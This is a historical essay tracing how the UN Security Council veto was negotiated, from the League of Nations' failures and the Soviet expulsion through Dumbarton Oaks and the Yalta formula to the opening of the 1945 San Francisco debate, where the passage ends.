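# The Security Council veto and Soviet founding membership in the United Nations

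## The League's failure and the plan for a new security organization

Any permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can block a decision by voting against it, a power known as the veto. The five permanent members are the United States, Britain, France, China and Russia, which took over the Soviet seat in 1991. The leading Allied powers worked out the veto rule in 1944 and 1945, and the other founding governments accepted it, many grudgingly, at the San Francisco conference that wrote the UN Charter.

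Many people believe that Stalin would never have joined the United Nations without a veto, and that without the Soviet Union the organization would have failed like its predecessor, the League of Nations. Testing these claims requires looking closely at what the veto covers and at the history before 1944, since the League's members also had vetoes and the League expelled the Soviet Union.

### The Security Council and Article 27

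Every member state has one vote in the UN's General Assembly. The Assembly can debate almost anything, but on questions of peace and security it can only make recommendations. The smaller Security Council can order sanctions that all UN members must apply, and it can authorize force. In 1945 it had eleven members, five of them permanent and six elected by the Assembly for two-year terms. An amendment that took effect in 1965 raised the number of elected members to ten and the total to fifteen.

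Article 27 of the Charter contains the Security Council's voting rule. The United Nations' *Article 27*, an official survey of the Council's early practice, reproduces the 1945 wording. It gave each member one vote and required any seven votes for decisions on "procedural matters". Decisions "on all other matters" required seven votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". This requirement gives the permanent members their veto, although the article never uses the word "veto". The 1965 amendment changed only the number of votes required, from seven to nine in both cases.

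The voting rules also give the elected members some power. Even when the five permanent members voted together, they needed two more votes to pass a proposal in 1945, and they need four today. Five of the six elected members could therefore block a proposal in 1945 by withholding their votes, as seven of the ten can now. Only a permanent member can block one alone, and it must vote no to do so. Read literally, the requirement for "concurring votes" would also let a permanent member block a decision by abstaining, but in the Council's practice neither abstention nor absence has that effect.

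No veto applies to procedural matters, so Council members have reason to dispute which matters are procedural. According to the United Nations survey, by 1954 the Council had treated several kinds of decision as procedural without objection, including putting an item on the agenda, ordering the agenda and adjourning a meeting. Other cases were disputed. In July 1946 Canada asked to take part in a discussion of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union voted against the request. The Council's president declared it approved by nine votes to one, with one abstention, over a Soviet protest that the matter was not procedural.

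Article 27 also says that in decisions under Chapter VI of the Charter, "a party to a dispute shall abstain from voting". Chapter VI covers peaceful settlement, in which the Council recommends ways for states to resolve their disputes. The clause does not apply to Chapter VII, which covers binding enforcement measures such as sanctions or force. A permanent member must therefore abstain when the Council recommends terms for settling its own dispute, but it may vote against sanctions on itself.

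### Collective security and a concert of powers

Whether that last feature is a scandal or plain good sense depends on what kind of organization one thinks the UN is.

Collective security is an arrangement in which all members undertake to act together against any aggressor. The historian Geoffrey Roberts, in *A League of Their Own*, quotes Stalin's plain explanation of it to the British minister Anthony Eden in Moscow in March 1935. Suppose, Stalin said, that the six people in the room had a pact of mutual assistance, and that Ivan Maisky, the Soviet ambassador to London, wanted to attack one of the others. Everyone else would join forces to beat Maisky. The pact protects people only if it applies to any of the six who attacks, including the strongest.

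A concert is a looser arrangement in which great powers regularly consult one another and act jointly only when they agree. The usual model is the Concert of Europe, through which the states that had defeated Napoleon tried to manage the continent after 1815. Members of a concert do not promise to fight a fellow member, and the arrangement is largely meant to avoid such a fight.

Collective security and a concert of great powers produce the same result when a small state attacks its neighbour and the great powers agree on how to respond. They differ when the aggressor is a great power, or a client that a great power wants to protect. A great-power veto then undermines the guarantee of collective security, but it merely describes how a concert works, because a concert depends on agreement among the great powers.

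### The League's voting rule and the states that left

The League of Nations, which began in January 1920, was a collective security organization on paper. Its founding treaty, reproduced in UN Geneva's *Covenant of the League of Nations*, committed members under Article 10 to preserve one another's territory and independence against external aggression. Under Article 16, a member that went to war in breach of its promises counted as having made war on all the others, who were to cut off trade and finance with it immediately. The provision for military action was weaker because the Council could only recommend what forces each government should contribute.

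The voting rule fit poorly with these pledges. Article 5 required "the agreement of all the Members of the League represented at the meeting" for decisions of both the Council and the Assembly, except on procedural matters, which a majority could decide. Every Council member, elected or permanent, thus had a veto. The number of elected seats grew from four in 1920 to eleven in 1936, according to notes in the U.S. State Department's annotated edition of the treaty, *The Covenant of the League of Nations*. In *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes*, the lawyer Robert James (2023) counts up to 15 vetoes in the Council and 58 in the Assembly.

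The unanimity rule had exceptions. When the Council or the Assembly reported on a dispute under Article 15, the parties' votes did not count. When the Council voted to expel a member for breaking the Covenant, only the other members had to agree. Article 11, which allowed the League to take any "wise and effectual" action against a threat of war, did not exclude the parties' votes, so an accused state could still block action under it.

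Japanese troops began to seize Manchuria from China in September 1931, and on 24 February 1933 the Assembly adopted a resolution that found against Japan. Only Japan voted no, and under the Article 15 exception its vote did not count. Because it had lost, Japan gave notice a month later that it would leave the League. James writes that Japan "vetoed a condemnatory resolution and exited the League", but Japan did not veto this resolution.

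Germany gave notice of withdrawal in October 1933, nine months after Hitler came to power, complaining that a disarmament conference had denied it equal rights. After Italy invaded Ethiopia, the members of the Council found on 7 October 1935 that it had broken the Covenant. The sanctions that followed left out coal, iron, steel and oil, as Roberts notes, and Italy still conquered the country. The League's members lifted the sanctions in July 1936, and Italy announced its withdrawal in December 1937. The Covenant required two years' notice, so Japan and Germany formally ceased to be members in 1935 and Italy in December 1939. The United States never joined, because its Senate refused consent to the treaty that contained the Covenant.

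### The expulsion of the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union joined the League on 18 September 1934, as other states were leaving, and received a permanent seat on the Council. Its foreign minister, Maxim Litvinov, became the League's most insistent advocate of action against aggressors. Roberts recounts that after the League's failure over Ethiopia, the Soviets proposed making sanctions mandatory whenever three-quarters of the Council voted for them, which would have ended any single member's veto over sanctions. The proposal was not adopted. It contrasts with the Soviet government's later insistence on unanimity, although in 1936 the likely targets of sanctions were Germany and Italy.

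By the autumn of 1939 Soviet policy had reversed. Stalin had signed a non-aggression pact with Hitler in August, and on 30 November the Red Army invaded Finland. Finland appealed to the League. The new Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, replied on 4 December that his government would not attend the meetings. Moscow maintained that there was no war, because it had recognized a Finnish "People's Government" of its own making and signed a treaty of friendship with it on 2 December. In a report on the appeal, the League of Nations (1939) concluded that without a Soviet delegation any attempt at mediation would be "fruitless".

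On 14 December the Assembly condemned the invasion. Its resolution, which the American diplomat Harold Tittmann cabled to Washington, stated that the Soviet Union had placed itself outside the Covenant and asked the Council to rule on the consequences. The same day, the Council used the expulsion clause of Article 16 to declare that the Soviet Union "is no longer a Member of the League" (League of Nations, 1939). James places the expulsion in a "Russo-Finnish War of 1940", but the Council's resolution is dated 14 December 1939. The war continued until March 1940.

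According to a Soviet statement in Moscow News, *Appraisal by Authoritative Soviet Circles Of Dec. 14 Resolution* (1939), only seven of the fifteen Council members voted for expulsion: Britain, France, Belgium, Bolivia, Egypt, South Africa and the Dominican Republic. It added that three of the seven had received their seats on the eve of the meeting. The statement is propaganda, and most of it is absurd (it denies that the Soviet Union was at war), but its account of the vote is consistent with that of a friendlier witness, the Irish delegate Francis Cremins. In *Extracts from a report from Francis T. Cremins to Joseph P. Walshe* (1939), he told Dublin that China, Yugoslavia and Greece had abstained in the Council, as had Finland, because it was the party making the appeal. On a plain reading, the expulsion clause required every other member present to concur, but the Council evidently did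 not treat abstention as an obstacle. Cremins thought the whole procedure "cleverly managed" and remarked that the ordinary rules had given way where convenient.

Of the six powers that had at some time held permanent seats on the League Council, only Britain and France now remained. In their statement, the Soviets pretended to be amused and pointed out that their country would "have its hands free". But Roberts describes the expulsion as a humiliation that they neither forgot nor forgave, and Stalin brought it up at Yalta when he argued about voting.

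### Four policemen

Franklin Roosevelt concluded from the League's experience that too many members had been given a say. When Molotov visited Washington in mid-1942, Roosevelt proposed that the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China police the world after the war and keep other countries disarmed. Stalin cabled back that the idea was "absolutely sound", but in his reply, as Roberts quotes it, he referred to a united military force of three powers and left out China.

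On 30 October 1943, the foreign ministers of the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union and the Chinese ambassador signed a declaration in Moscow. The United Nations' *The Moscow Declaration on General Security* reproduces the text, which was the first public commitment to a new security organization. In the fourth paragraph, the signatories recognized the need for a general international organization, open to large and small states and based on "the sovereign equality of all peace-loving States". In the fifth, they agreed to consult one another, and other allies "as occasion requires", with a view to joint action until such an organization existed. They also promised that after the war they would use their forces in other states only for the declaration's purposes and after joint consultation. None of the seven paragraphs dealt with voting.

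Roosevelt described his plan to Stalin at Tehran on 29 November 1943. The *Bohlen Minutes*, written by the American interpreter Charles Bohlen, record a plan with three bodies. About 35 states would meet from time to time to discuss issues and make recommendations. An executive committee of the four powers and six other states would handle non-military matters such as food, health and economic questions. Stalin asked whether this committee could bind other nations. Roosevelt replied yes and no, adding that he did not believe Congress would accept its decisions as binding. The third body, "The Four Policemen", could deal at once with any threat to the peace.

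Roosevelt cited Ethiopia as an example. He said that in 1935 he had begged France to close the Suez Canal to the Italians, but the French referred the matter to the League, which argued and "in the end did nothing". This was unfair to the League, which had tried sanctions, but it explains why he wanted a body small enough to act fast. The four powers would respond to trouble in a small country by closing its borders and imposing an embargo. If the threat was more serious, they would send an ultimatum, and then bomb and perhaps invade.

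Stalin doubted the plan, saying that small European states would resent being policed by China and that China would not be very powerful at the end of the war anyway. He suggested separate organizations for Europe and the Far East. He also pointed out that the plan might require American troops in Europe. Roosevelt answered that he had only ships and planes in mind, and that Britain and the Soviet Union would have to supply the armies. Stalin worried most about Germany, which he expected to recover within 15 to 20 years. He wanted the victors to hold strategic strong points around Germany and Japan, and Roosevelt said that he agreed entirely.

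Two days later they returned to the subject briefly. In *Tehran Conference*, Bohlen (1943) reports that Roosevelt called the policing scheme "just an idea" that needed further study. Molotov reminded him that the governments had agreed in Moscow to study how to assure "the leading role of the four great powers", a phrase not in the published declaration. Stalin said he had changed his mind and now favored a single world-wide organization.

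No one in either conversation asked what would happen if the policemen disagreed, or if the threat came from one of them. Roosevelt came near the question in a radio talk on Christmas Eve, when he said, as James quotes him, that there could be no new aggressor as long as the four powers "stick together in determination to keep the peace". That is the logic of a concert of great powers, and it depends entirely on their staying united. Yet the organization he and the others had promised in Moscow was to rest on the equality of all states and provide general security, which is the language of the League.

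Boris Shtein, a Soviet diplomat with long experience of the League, combined the two ideas in a paper dated 16 December 1943, written for a commission that Litvinov headed. In Roberts's summary of the plan, a council of the four powers alone would run the organization and decide by unanimity, while an assembly would meet once a year to discuss whatever the council referred to it. All member states would have to impose sanctions on an aggressor when the council directed, or lose their membership. As in collective security, every member had a duty to act, but as in a concert, that duty arose only when all four powers agreed. Small states would have had to join sanctions against any aggressor except one of the four, or a country that one of the four chose to shield.

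## Voting in one's own dispute: Dumbarton Oaks and the Yalta formula

Shtein assumed that the great powers would have a veto, and by the summer of 1944 so did the American and British planners. The American plan of December 1943 required the four powers' agreement for the council's main security decisions. James Byrnes, who went to Yalta with Roosevelt and later became Secretary of State, recalls in *Byrnes Describes Early Differences* that the Americans did not want their forces committed without their consent.

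The governments disagreed about the narrower question of whether a permanent member should keep its vote, and with it the power to block a decision, in a dispute to which it was a party. Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin all wanted a veto, and in 1944 the American and British negotiators objected only to its use by a state in its own case. Accounts of the UN's founding often confuse this question with whether there should be a veto at all, so that Stalin appears to have demanded a veto that Roosevelt and Churchill resisted.

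If a permanent member had to abstain at every stage of its own disputes, the others could order sanctions against it, as collective security requires. But if it kept its vote throughout, the council could act only against states other than the permanent members and their friends. The Americans had not decided on a rule when they circulated their proposals on 18 July 1944. The proposals stated only that the governments should work out a special voting procedure for disputes involving a permanent member.

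### Deadlock at Dumbarton Oaks

American, British and Soviet delegations began meeting in August 1944 at Dumbarton Oaks, a mansion in Washington. The delegations were led by Edward Stettinius, the American Under Secretary of State; Sir Alexander Cadogan, the senior official of the British Foreign Office; and Andrei Gromyko, the 35-year-old Soviet ambassador. The British held that no party to a dispute should vote on it, and the Americans, under instructions, soon took much the same position.

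*Extracts From the Personal Diary of the Under Secretary of State (Stettinius)* describes a half-hour talk between Stettinius and Gromyko beside the swimming pool in late August. Gromyko said that the unanimity of the four powers must be preserved. Stettinius answered that Roosevelt had spoken to him about it only the night before, and that the American public would balk at a plan under which a party could vote on its own case. Gromyko then suggested using general wording and leaving the decision for later. Over tea that day, Stettinius and Cadogan argued that small nations would never accept the Soviet rule, but Gromyko refused to recognize the point. As a fallback, Cadogan thought that the council might ask a great power not to vote, and that if it insisted, the others would at least know where they stood.

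In early September Stettinius warned that failure to settle the matter might endanger the whole project. Gromyko agreed that the matter was that important. But according to the *Memorandum by the Under Secretary of State (Stettinius)*, he replied "rather unyieldingly" that he had nothing to propose except a special procedure for great powers involved in disputes. This was the American wording of July, so the Soviets could present themselves as defending the original American paper against an American change of mind.

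Roosevelt tried next, receiving Gromyko in his bedroom on the morning of 8 September with Stettinius present. Gromyko indicated that he could give way on nearly everything else, including the economic and social council the Americans wanted and the international air force the Soviets had asked for. In their original paper, the Americans had proposed that the council decide by a simple majority, which pleased the Soviets, but they had since become willing to require two-thirds. Roosevelt offered to return to a simple majority if that would help Gromyko at home.

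Roosevelt then told Gromyko that in America a husband and wife in trouble can always state their case but never vote on it. He traced this idea of fair play to the founding fathers and said the Soviet proposal would run into difficulty in the Senate. Gromyko took this gracefully and asked how best to explain it in Moscow. Stettinius had brought a draft telegram to Stalin, written by Bohlen. Roosevelt liked it but wanted to add the husband-and-wife comparison and more about the Senate and the smaller nations. The telegram went out the same day.

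The Soviet refusal came on 13 September. Negotiators drafted a compromise the same day, but no government adopted it. Stalin answered Roosevelt on 14 September. In the embassy's translation, *Marshal Stalin to President Roosevelt* (Stalin, 1944), he insisted on the "unanimity of the four leading powers on all questions", including those that directly concerned one of them. He endorsed the "initial American proposal" of a special procedure and warned that any other course would destroy an agreement reached at Tehran. The American minutes of the Tehran talks contain no agreement about voting, so he was probably stretching Roosevelt's talk of four policemen acting together. He was more candid in his other reason, that the Soviet Union could not ignore "certain absurd prejudices" that often stood in the way of an objective attitude toward it. He expected the Soviet Union to be in a minority on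 the council and other governments to judge its disputes unfairly.

Some people on the Western side thought the Soviet terms acceptable. Sir Owen Dixon, Australia's envoy in Washington, reported in *Dixon to Evatt* (1944) that he had told the British Embassy he personally thought it better to let a permanent member block decisions in its own disputes than to let the conference end without agreement. Jan Smuts, the South African prime minister, urged a similar view on Churchill that month. But Dixon added that Roosevelt and Churchill, who were meeting in Quebec, did not accept it.

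By 21 September the negotiators could either adjourn or hope for a quick compromise, which they thought unlikely. Stettinius (1944), in *Memorandum by the Under Secretary of State (Stettinius) to President Roosevelt*, sets out the American delegation's worries. An adjournment might damage military cooperation with the Soviet Union. It might also force the government to state its position publicly, and the debate that followed would make a later compromise harder to accept. Delay could help the isolationists, who opposed joining any such organization. But a compromise might offend the small states badly enough to harm the organization. On balance the delegation recommended adjourning, publishing what the governments had agreed, and seeking a compromise at a higher level, perhaps along the lines of the 13 September draft.

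Roosevelt accepted this calmly. Although he had emphasized the Senate in talking to Gromyko two weeks earlier, he now saw no serious domestic difficulty and called the draft a preliminary working paper, as Stettinius records in *Extract from the Personal Diary of the Under Secretary of State (Stettinius)*. Roosevelt complained that he could not interest Churchill in the subject at all. General Stanley Embick said the Joint Chiefs of Staff would accept postponement if it did not harm cooperation with the Soviets. Roosevelt and Secretary of State Cordell Hull thought only the heads of government or their foreign ministers could settle the question.

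### The compromise of 5 December

The governments published the results on 9 October as a set of proposals that left the section on voting open. DFAT's *Dumbarton Oaks Proposals* (1944), an Australian government edition, gives the text, which became the basis for the UN Charter. TIME's *The Rights of Big Nations* had already reported that Britain, the United States and China opposed letting any nation vote in its own dispute, while Russia believed that a major power should have a vote on everything.

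The way out was to apply different voting rules to different parts of the council's work. A draft memorandum by the U.S. State Department, which the Joint Chiefs approved that autumn, distinguished the proposals' two main procedures for keeping the peace, which were helping states to settle their disputes peacefully and using sanctions or force. On 5 December Roosevelt sent Stalin and Churchill a formula under which a permanent member would abstain in its own disputes during peaceful settlement but keep its vote on all other substantive matters.

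Stalin rejected it on 27 December. Two weeks later Gromyko and Leo Pasvolsky, the State Department official in charge of drafting, went through the whole argument in Russian. *Memorandum by the Special Assistant to the Secretary of State (Pasvolsky)* (1945) gives the fullest surviving statement of both cases from the negotiation.

Gromyko began by saying that the formula was no different from what the Americans had argued at Dumbarton Oaks. Pasvolsky replied that it was a substantial change. The Americans now accepted great-power unanimity whenever the council took action, even against one of the great powers. They asked only that the great powers be treated like other states when the council tried to settle a dispute peacefully. He conceded that the formula closely resembled the September draft, but that draft had never been an accepted American position. Pasvolsky had an obvious interest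 in making the concession look large, but Stettinius's September memorandum supports him. It shows that the Americans then shared the British position that no party to a dispute should vote at all.

Gromyko argued that the great powers had to appear united as well as be united. The small countries wanted peace above all, he said, and peace depended on great-power unity. The great powers could split as early as the council's decision on whether a dispute was likely to threaten the peace, and it would make little difference that this decision was only preliminary. Requiring them to abstain from voting on their own disputes would amount to admitting that nobody could trust their declarations. He thought the Americans were giving too much weight to moral and legal issues and too little to politics.

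Pasvolsky replied that no voting rule could hide a disagreement. Even with a veto on everything, members would have to discuss a question before they voted on it, and the great powers might publicly take opposite sides. The only way to prevent this would be to let the council's president forbid any discussion or vote unless he was sure the great powers would agree. Gromyko readily admitted that neither government would give a president that much power. In answer to the point about trust, Pasvolsky said that a great power that could stop all public discussion of its own disputes would look afraid of public opinion.

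This argument seems to have moved Gromyko a little. Speaking personally, he wondered whether the council could freely discuss any matter, including those involving the great powers, but decide nothing without their unanimous vote. Pasvolsky called the idea extremely interesting and asked why they should not go one step further and adopt the American voting rule. They now differed only over a handful of decisions about peaceful settlement, none of which would bind the great power concerned. Gromyko said he would like to think about it. Before leaving, he asked whether the British had replied yet and said with a smile that perhaps they would find a way out.

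The British accepted the formula a few days later. In *The Acting Counsellor of the British Embassy (Wright)* (1945), Michael Wright confirmed this to Pasvolsky on 14 January, though he admitted his government was still not entirely clear about the effect of one clause, which applied the abstention rule when the council encouraged states to settle a local dispute through a regional organization.

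Roosevelt was less sure of the formula than his officials were. In January he worried that the United States would lose its vote on peaceful settlement in a dispute with Mexico. On 11 January he met members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and, according to Dean Acheson of the State Department, went further than expected toward the Soviet view. Stettinius, in *Extracts From the Diary of Edward R. Stettinius, Jr., Secretary of State*, notes that the President thought "we would probably have to yield to the Russians" on unanimity. In return he expected them to drop their demand for seventeen votes in the Assembly, one for the Soviet Union and one for each of its sixteen republics. The bargain at Yalta was nearly the reverse, with the Soviet Union giving ground on unanimity and the United States on extra Assembly votes.

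### The Yalta formula

Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin met at Yalta in the Crimea from 4 to 11 February 1945. Stettinius, by now Secretary of State, explained the American proposal at the third full meeting, on 6 February. *Malta & Crimea Conferences (ARGONAUT)* transcribes Bohlen's minutes, which contain the text Stettinius read out. That text became Article 27 of the Charter almost word for word. It required seven votes for a decision, gave the permanent members a veto on everything except procedure, and required parties to a dispute to abstain from votes on its peaceful settlement.

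The number seven itself split an earlier difference. A simple majority of eleven is six and a two-thirds majority is eight.

Stettinius then read two lists showing how the formula would work. Under the first, every permanent member would have a veto, whether or not it was involved in the matter:

- recommending to the Assembly that it admit, suspend or expel a member, or elect a particular Secretary-General
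- restoring the rights of a suspended member
- deciding whether the parties' failure to settle a dispute, or any other action by a country, threatened or broke the peace
- deciding what measures to take in response, how to carry them out, and whether to let a regional organization use enforcement
- approving agreements under which states would supply armed forces to the council
- drawing up plans for regulating armaments
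- judging whether a regional organization's nature and activities were consistent with the purposes of the new one

The second list covered decisions about peaceful settlement. Permanent members would have a veto here too, but no state could vote on a dispute to which it was a party:

- whether a dispute or situation was likely to threaten the peace if it continued
- whether to call on the parties to settle it by means of their own choice
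- whether to recommend methods and procedures for settling it
- whether to ask the international court for advice on its legal aspects
- whether to ask a regional organization to take up a local dispute

The entries about threats to the peace look alike but involve different voting rules. If the Council found that a dispute might threaten the peace if it went on, it could only make recommendations, so a party to the dispute had to abstain. If it found that the dispute had become a threat, it could move to sanctions and force, and a permanent member could vote even if it was a party.

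The abstention rule also did not affect the other permanent members' vetoes, so a great power that was party to a dispute needed only one of them on its side to block even a recommendation. The formula required abstention only in a "dispute", while the list also mentioned a "situation". Stettinius's explanation did not cover how the council would decide which of the two it was dealing with, or who counted as a party. A permanent member could keep its vote if it got its quarrel classed as a situation.

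American officials often described the concession they wanted as limited to discussion. Stettinius told Roosevelt on 2 February, in a memorandum transcribed in *America at war! (1941–)*, that a party would lose its vote "only with respect to discussion". The second list goes beyond discussion, because the council would be making recommendations. This loose language helped cause a serious quarrel in June 1945 over whether a veto could stop the council from discussing a dispute.

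### Hong Kong, Suez and a great power at war

Churchill told the meeting that he had disliked the Dumbarton Oaks plan because he wanted it to reflect the real position of the three great powers, but that Roosevelt's formula had removed his anxieties. To show why, he imagined China asking for the return of Hong Kong, a British colony since the 1840s.

Under the formula, China could bring its claim to the council and argue for it. The council would then vote on whether the dispute was likely to threaten the peace. Britain and China would both have to abstain, and seven of the other nine members would have to vote yes, including the United States, the Soviet Union and France, which was to have the fifth permanent seat. If they did, the council could call on the two governments to negotiate, or could recommend a method such as arbitration, again without British or Chinese votes. Stettinius's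 list covered methods and procedures of settlement but not its terms, so it gave the council no basis for recommending that Britain hand over the colony. The Charter later added a power to recommend terms, but Britain could still refuse to follow a recommendation.

If Britain did refuse, China might ask the council to find that the failure to settle the dispute now threatened the peace. That decision was on the first list, so Britain could vote again and veto it. Britain could also veto sanctions or the use of force. Churchill concluded that Britain would not have to return Hong Kong unless it felt it should. Notes that the American official Alger Hiss took at the table, also transcribed in *America at war! (1941–)*, agree with the minutes that Britain would have the right to use its veto "to stop all further action" against Britain.

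China would have the same protection. If it gave up on the council and sent troops into Hong Kong, it could veto any finding that it had broken the peace.

Stalin interrupted to ask whether Egypt would be a member of the Assembly. Anthony Eden, by then Foreign Secretary, said that it would, but that it would not sit on the council unless elected. Stalin then asked the others to suppose that Egypt raised the question of the Suez Canal. Churchill asked to finish with Hong Kong first, and afterwards gave the same answer for Suez.

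The vote count would differ slightly if Egypt had no seat on the council. Only Britain would have to abstain on peaceful settlement, and a recommendation would need seven of the other ten votes, including those of all four remaining permanent members. Egypt could state its case but not vote. Britain could then veto any further action, as it could in China's case. Churchill thought the United States would be equally safe if Argentina brought a complaint against it.

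Hong Kong and Suez were claims against territory or rights that a great power already held, so the power could win by doing nothing. The formula faces a harder test when a permanent member attacks another country. If the Yalta rules had been in force when the Soviet Union invaded Finland in 1939, Finland could have appealed to the council. With the Soviet Union abstaining and no other permanent member opposed, the council could have found the dispute dangerous and recommended mediation. If the Red Army had kept advancing, the council would have had to find a breach of the peace before it could impose sanctions or use force, and the Soviet Union could have vetoed that finding. The League expelled the Soviet Union, but the other members could not have done so under the Yalta rules, because expulsion needed a recommendation from the council and was on the first list.

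The other members could still help Finland individually, and the Assembly could debate the invasion. But the organization itself could only advise a permanent member at war, and another permanent member could veto that advice.

Churchill and Stettinius both told Stalin, as a point in the formula's favor, that the organization could not direct its power against any permanent member.

### Stalin's objections

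Stalin said he wanted to study the document because he could not catch all its implications by ear. He apologized for not having examined the Dumbarton Oaks proposals in detail, having been busy with other matters. He then summarized the formula correctly. Permanent members could vote in conflicts that called for sanctions even if they were parties to the conflict, but no party could vote when the conflict could be settled peacefully.

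He doubted that states would be content just to speak. China would want a decision about Hong Kong, he said, and Egypt would want one about Suez, and both would have friends in the Assembly. The Russians were accused of spending too much time on voting procedure, he said, but they cared about it because they were interested in decisions, not discussions.

Churchill had said that the great powers should let others be heard, or it would look as though the three of them were trying to rule the world. Stalin pretended to wonder which power Churchill meant. He said it could not be Britain or the United States, which left only the Soviet Union. He remarked that two great powers had already accepted a document that would clear them of the charge, but the third had not yet agreed. Churchill explained that he had meant all three together.

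Stalin then raised what he called a more serious question. While the three leaders lived, he said, none would lead his country into aggression, but in ten years they might all be gone, and a new generation would not remember the horrors of the war. He argued that the greatest danger was a conflict among the three powers themselves, and that the charter's main task should be to prevent it. This was a reasonable argument for a concert of great powers, but it does not by itself justify letting a power use its veto in its own disputes. As Pasvolsky had told Gromyko, blocking a decision does not settle the underlying quarrel. Churchill replied similarly that the organization could not eliminate disputes between the great powers, so diplomacy would have to deal with them.

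Then Stalin brought up the League. He said his colleagues in Moscow could not forget December 1939, when Britain and France had instigated the Soviet Union's expulsion and mobilized world opinion against it, even speaking of a crusade. Churchill answered that the two governments had been very angry at the time, and that the Dumbarton Oaks proposals made any such action impossible. Stalin replied that he was thinking of the mobilization of opinion, not of expulsion.

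The formula offered no protection against that. Churchill could say only that it might happen to any nation. He doubted that Roosevelt or Stalin would lead a savage attack on Britain, and he did not expect one against either of their countries. Roosevelt pointed out that the world would learn of any differences among the great powers whatever the voting rule, and that nobody could prevent debate in the Assembly. His reply followed a paper prepared by the U.S. State Department, *United States Delegation Memorandum* (1945), almost word for word. The memorandum also contained a blunter argument, that American opinion and the smaller nations might not accept the organization without the American formula.

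### Acceptance, and a request for more seats

The next day Molotov announced that the proposals were "entirely acceptable" and he had no comments. He said that Stettinius's report and Churchill's remarks had clarified the subject, and that the Soviet government now felt the formula fully guaranteed the unity of the great powers in preserving peace. Bohlen records that Roosevelt called this a great step forward.

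Yet the formula was in substance the one that Stalin had refused six weeks before. On 6 February Stalin had asked what was new in it since December, and Roosevelt had told him that nothing significant had changed, though Stettinius mentioned a minor change of drafting. Perhaps the explanation of the two lists made a difference. Gromyko's remarks in January suggest that the Soviets had not fully understood how little they would give up under the formula, and Churchill had spent much of the afternoon explaining this. But Molotov also had another reason to be agreeable, because he asked for more seats in the same speech.

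At Dumbarton Oaks, Gromyko had asked for all sixteen Soviet republics to be founding members. The Americans had persuaded him to drop the subject for the time being, but he raised it again with Pasvolsky on 11 January, saying that most of the republics were much more important than Liberia or Guatemala and ran their own foreign affairs. Pasvolsky asked whether he really considered them independent countries. Gromyko said that of course they were, though they were also closely connected as members of a federation.

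Molotov now said that he would be satisfied with three republics, or at least two. He named Ukraine, White Russia (now Belarus) and Lithuania, which the Soviet Union had annexed in 1940. He said they had been the first to be invaded and had made the greatest sacrifices, and compared them to the British Dominions, such as Canada and Australia, which had gradually won their own place in international affairs. When Roosevelt asked, Molotov confirmed that the seats would be in the Assembly. They would give Moscow extra votes there but no additional veto.

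Roosevelt was wary, saying that extra votes for the larger nations might undermine the principle of one vote for each member. He discussed the size of Brazil and proposed that the foreign ministers study the matter. Churchill was warmer because he had Dominions to protect, and said that his heart went out to "mighty Russia". He also said that he was hearing the request for the first time, although Molotov had just reminded everyone that it had come up at Dumbarton Oaks.

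India made the Western position awkward because Britain still ruled it, yet it had its own place among the wartime United Nations. *U.S. Delegation Memorandum*, an American paper for the conference, answered that India had been developing its own international relations for some time, and that people generally regarded it as having more of the attributes of a separate nation than the Soviet republics.

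The foreign ministers took up the question on 8 February. Britain and the United States agreed to support founding membership for Ukraine and White Russia at the coming conference, and Lithuania was no longer considered. Roosevelt remained uneasy about how this would look at home. In a letter to Churchill transcribed in *Malta & Crimea Conferences (ARGONAUT)*, he said he might propose extra votes for the United States as well, and he enclosed a letter to Stalin on the same subject. The Americans never made the proposal at the conference.

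According to TIME's *The Tangled Web*, Roosevelt later told several members of Congress in confidence that Stalin had first asked for sixteen additional votes, that he himself had countered by demanding one for each of the 48 American states, and that Stalin had then settled for three votes in all. The total is right, but the minutes of 7 February do not support this account of the bargaining. Molotov's opening request was for three republics, or at least two, and Roosevelt asked only for further study.

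### What each side gave up

At Dumbarton Oaks the Americans had defended the rule that no state should vote on its own dispute at any stage. They later kept this rule only for the five kinds of decision about peaceful settlement on Stettinius's second list. For threats to the peace, sanctions, force and expulsion, they accepted the Soviet position that a permanent member could vote and block a decision even when it was the accused. The British had defended the same rule and made the same concession, to Churchill's evident relief.

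The Soviet Union gave up its vote, and so its veto, on those five kinds of decision whenever it was a party to the dispute. In September Stalin had demanded unanimity on all questions, and in December he refused this exception. He still kept a veto over every measure that could bind or punish the Soviet Union, and over the peaceful settlement of any dispute between other states.

On the separate matter of seats, the Soviets reduced their request from sixteen republics to two. The Americans and British had resisted seats for any of the republics but agreed to support those two. Both sides kept the veto itself, which none of the three governments had proposed to give up.

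## Whether a veto can stop discussion: the crisis of June 1945

The Yalta formula exempted procedural matters from the veto but did not define them. Stettinius's two lists covered only decisions subject to a veto, and neither included the earlier step of taking up a complaint and beginning to discuss it. If that step counted as substantive rather than procedural, a permanent member could use its veto to keep the Council from even hearing a complaint.

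American officials had made statements supporting each reading. At Yalta, Stettinius had emphasized that every country should get a fair hearing. But he had also told Roosevelt, imprecisely, that parties to a dispute would lose their vote only on discussion. This implied that discussion fell under the voting rule for peaceful settlement, which lets the other permanent members keep their vetoes.

### The questionnaire

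The San Francisco conference opened on 25 April 1945, two weeks after Roosevelt's death had made Harry Truman president. A committee began to debate the veto on 17 May. Frank Forde and H. V. Evatt, the ministers leading the Australian delegation, described the debate in a cable home, *Forde and Evatt to Chifley* (1945). New Zealand complained that the formula was far from clear and asked the four sponsoring governments to explain which decisions a veto could block. Only Britain responded. Cadogan gave his personal opinion that a veto could not block an inquiry or investigation into a dispute.

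A subcommittee then put the smaller states' questions in writing. Papers Past's *Allied Talks*, a New Zealand newspaper report of 23 May that cites the New York Times, gives the number as 22, though some later accounts count 23. The nineteenth question, which proved the most important, was whether a veto would apply to the decision on whether a matter was procedural.

The sponsoring governments disagreed about how to reply. The U.S. State Department's *Minutes of the Fifty-Fifth Meeting (Executive Session) of the United States Delegation* (1945) show Pasvolsky blaming the questionnaire on "a badly considered remark of the Russian Delegation", which he took for a delaying tactic. The Soviets had since changed their minds and wanted to issue only a general statement, while the British felt bound to answer the specific questions.

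By 26 May, officials of the five powers had drafted a general statement, much of which defended the formula. This embarrassed the Americans, several of whom disliked the formula. Senator Arthur Vandenberg, the leading Republican in the delegation, said he accepted it only because he had to. Harold Stassen, a former governor of Minnesota, said he could agree to something he did not believe in but would not say he believed in it.

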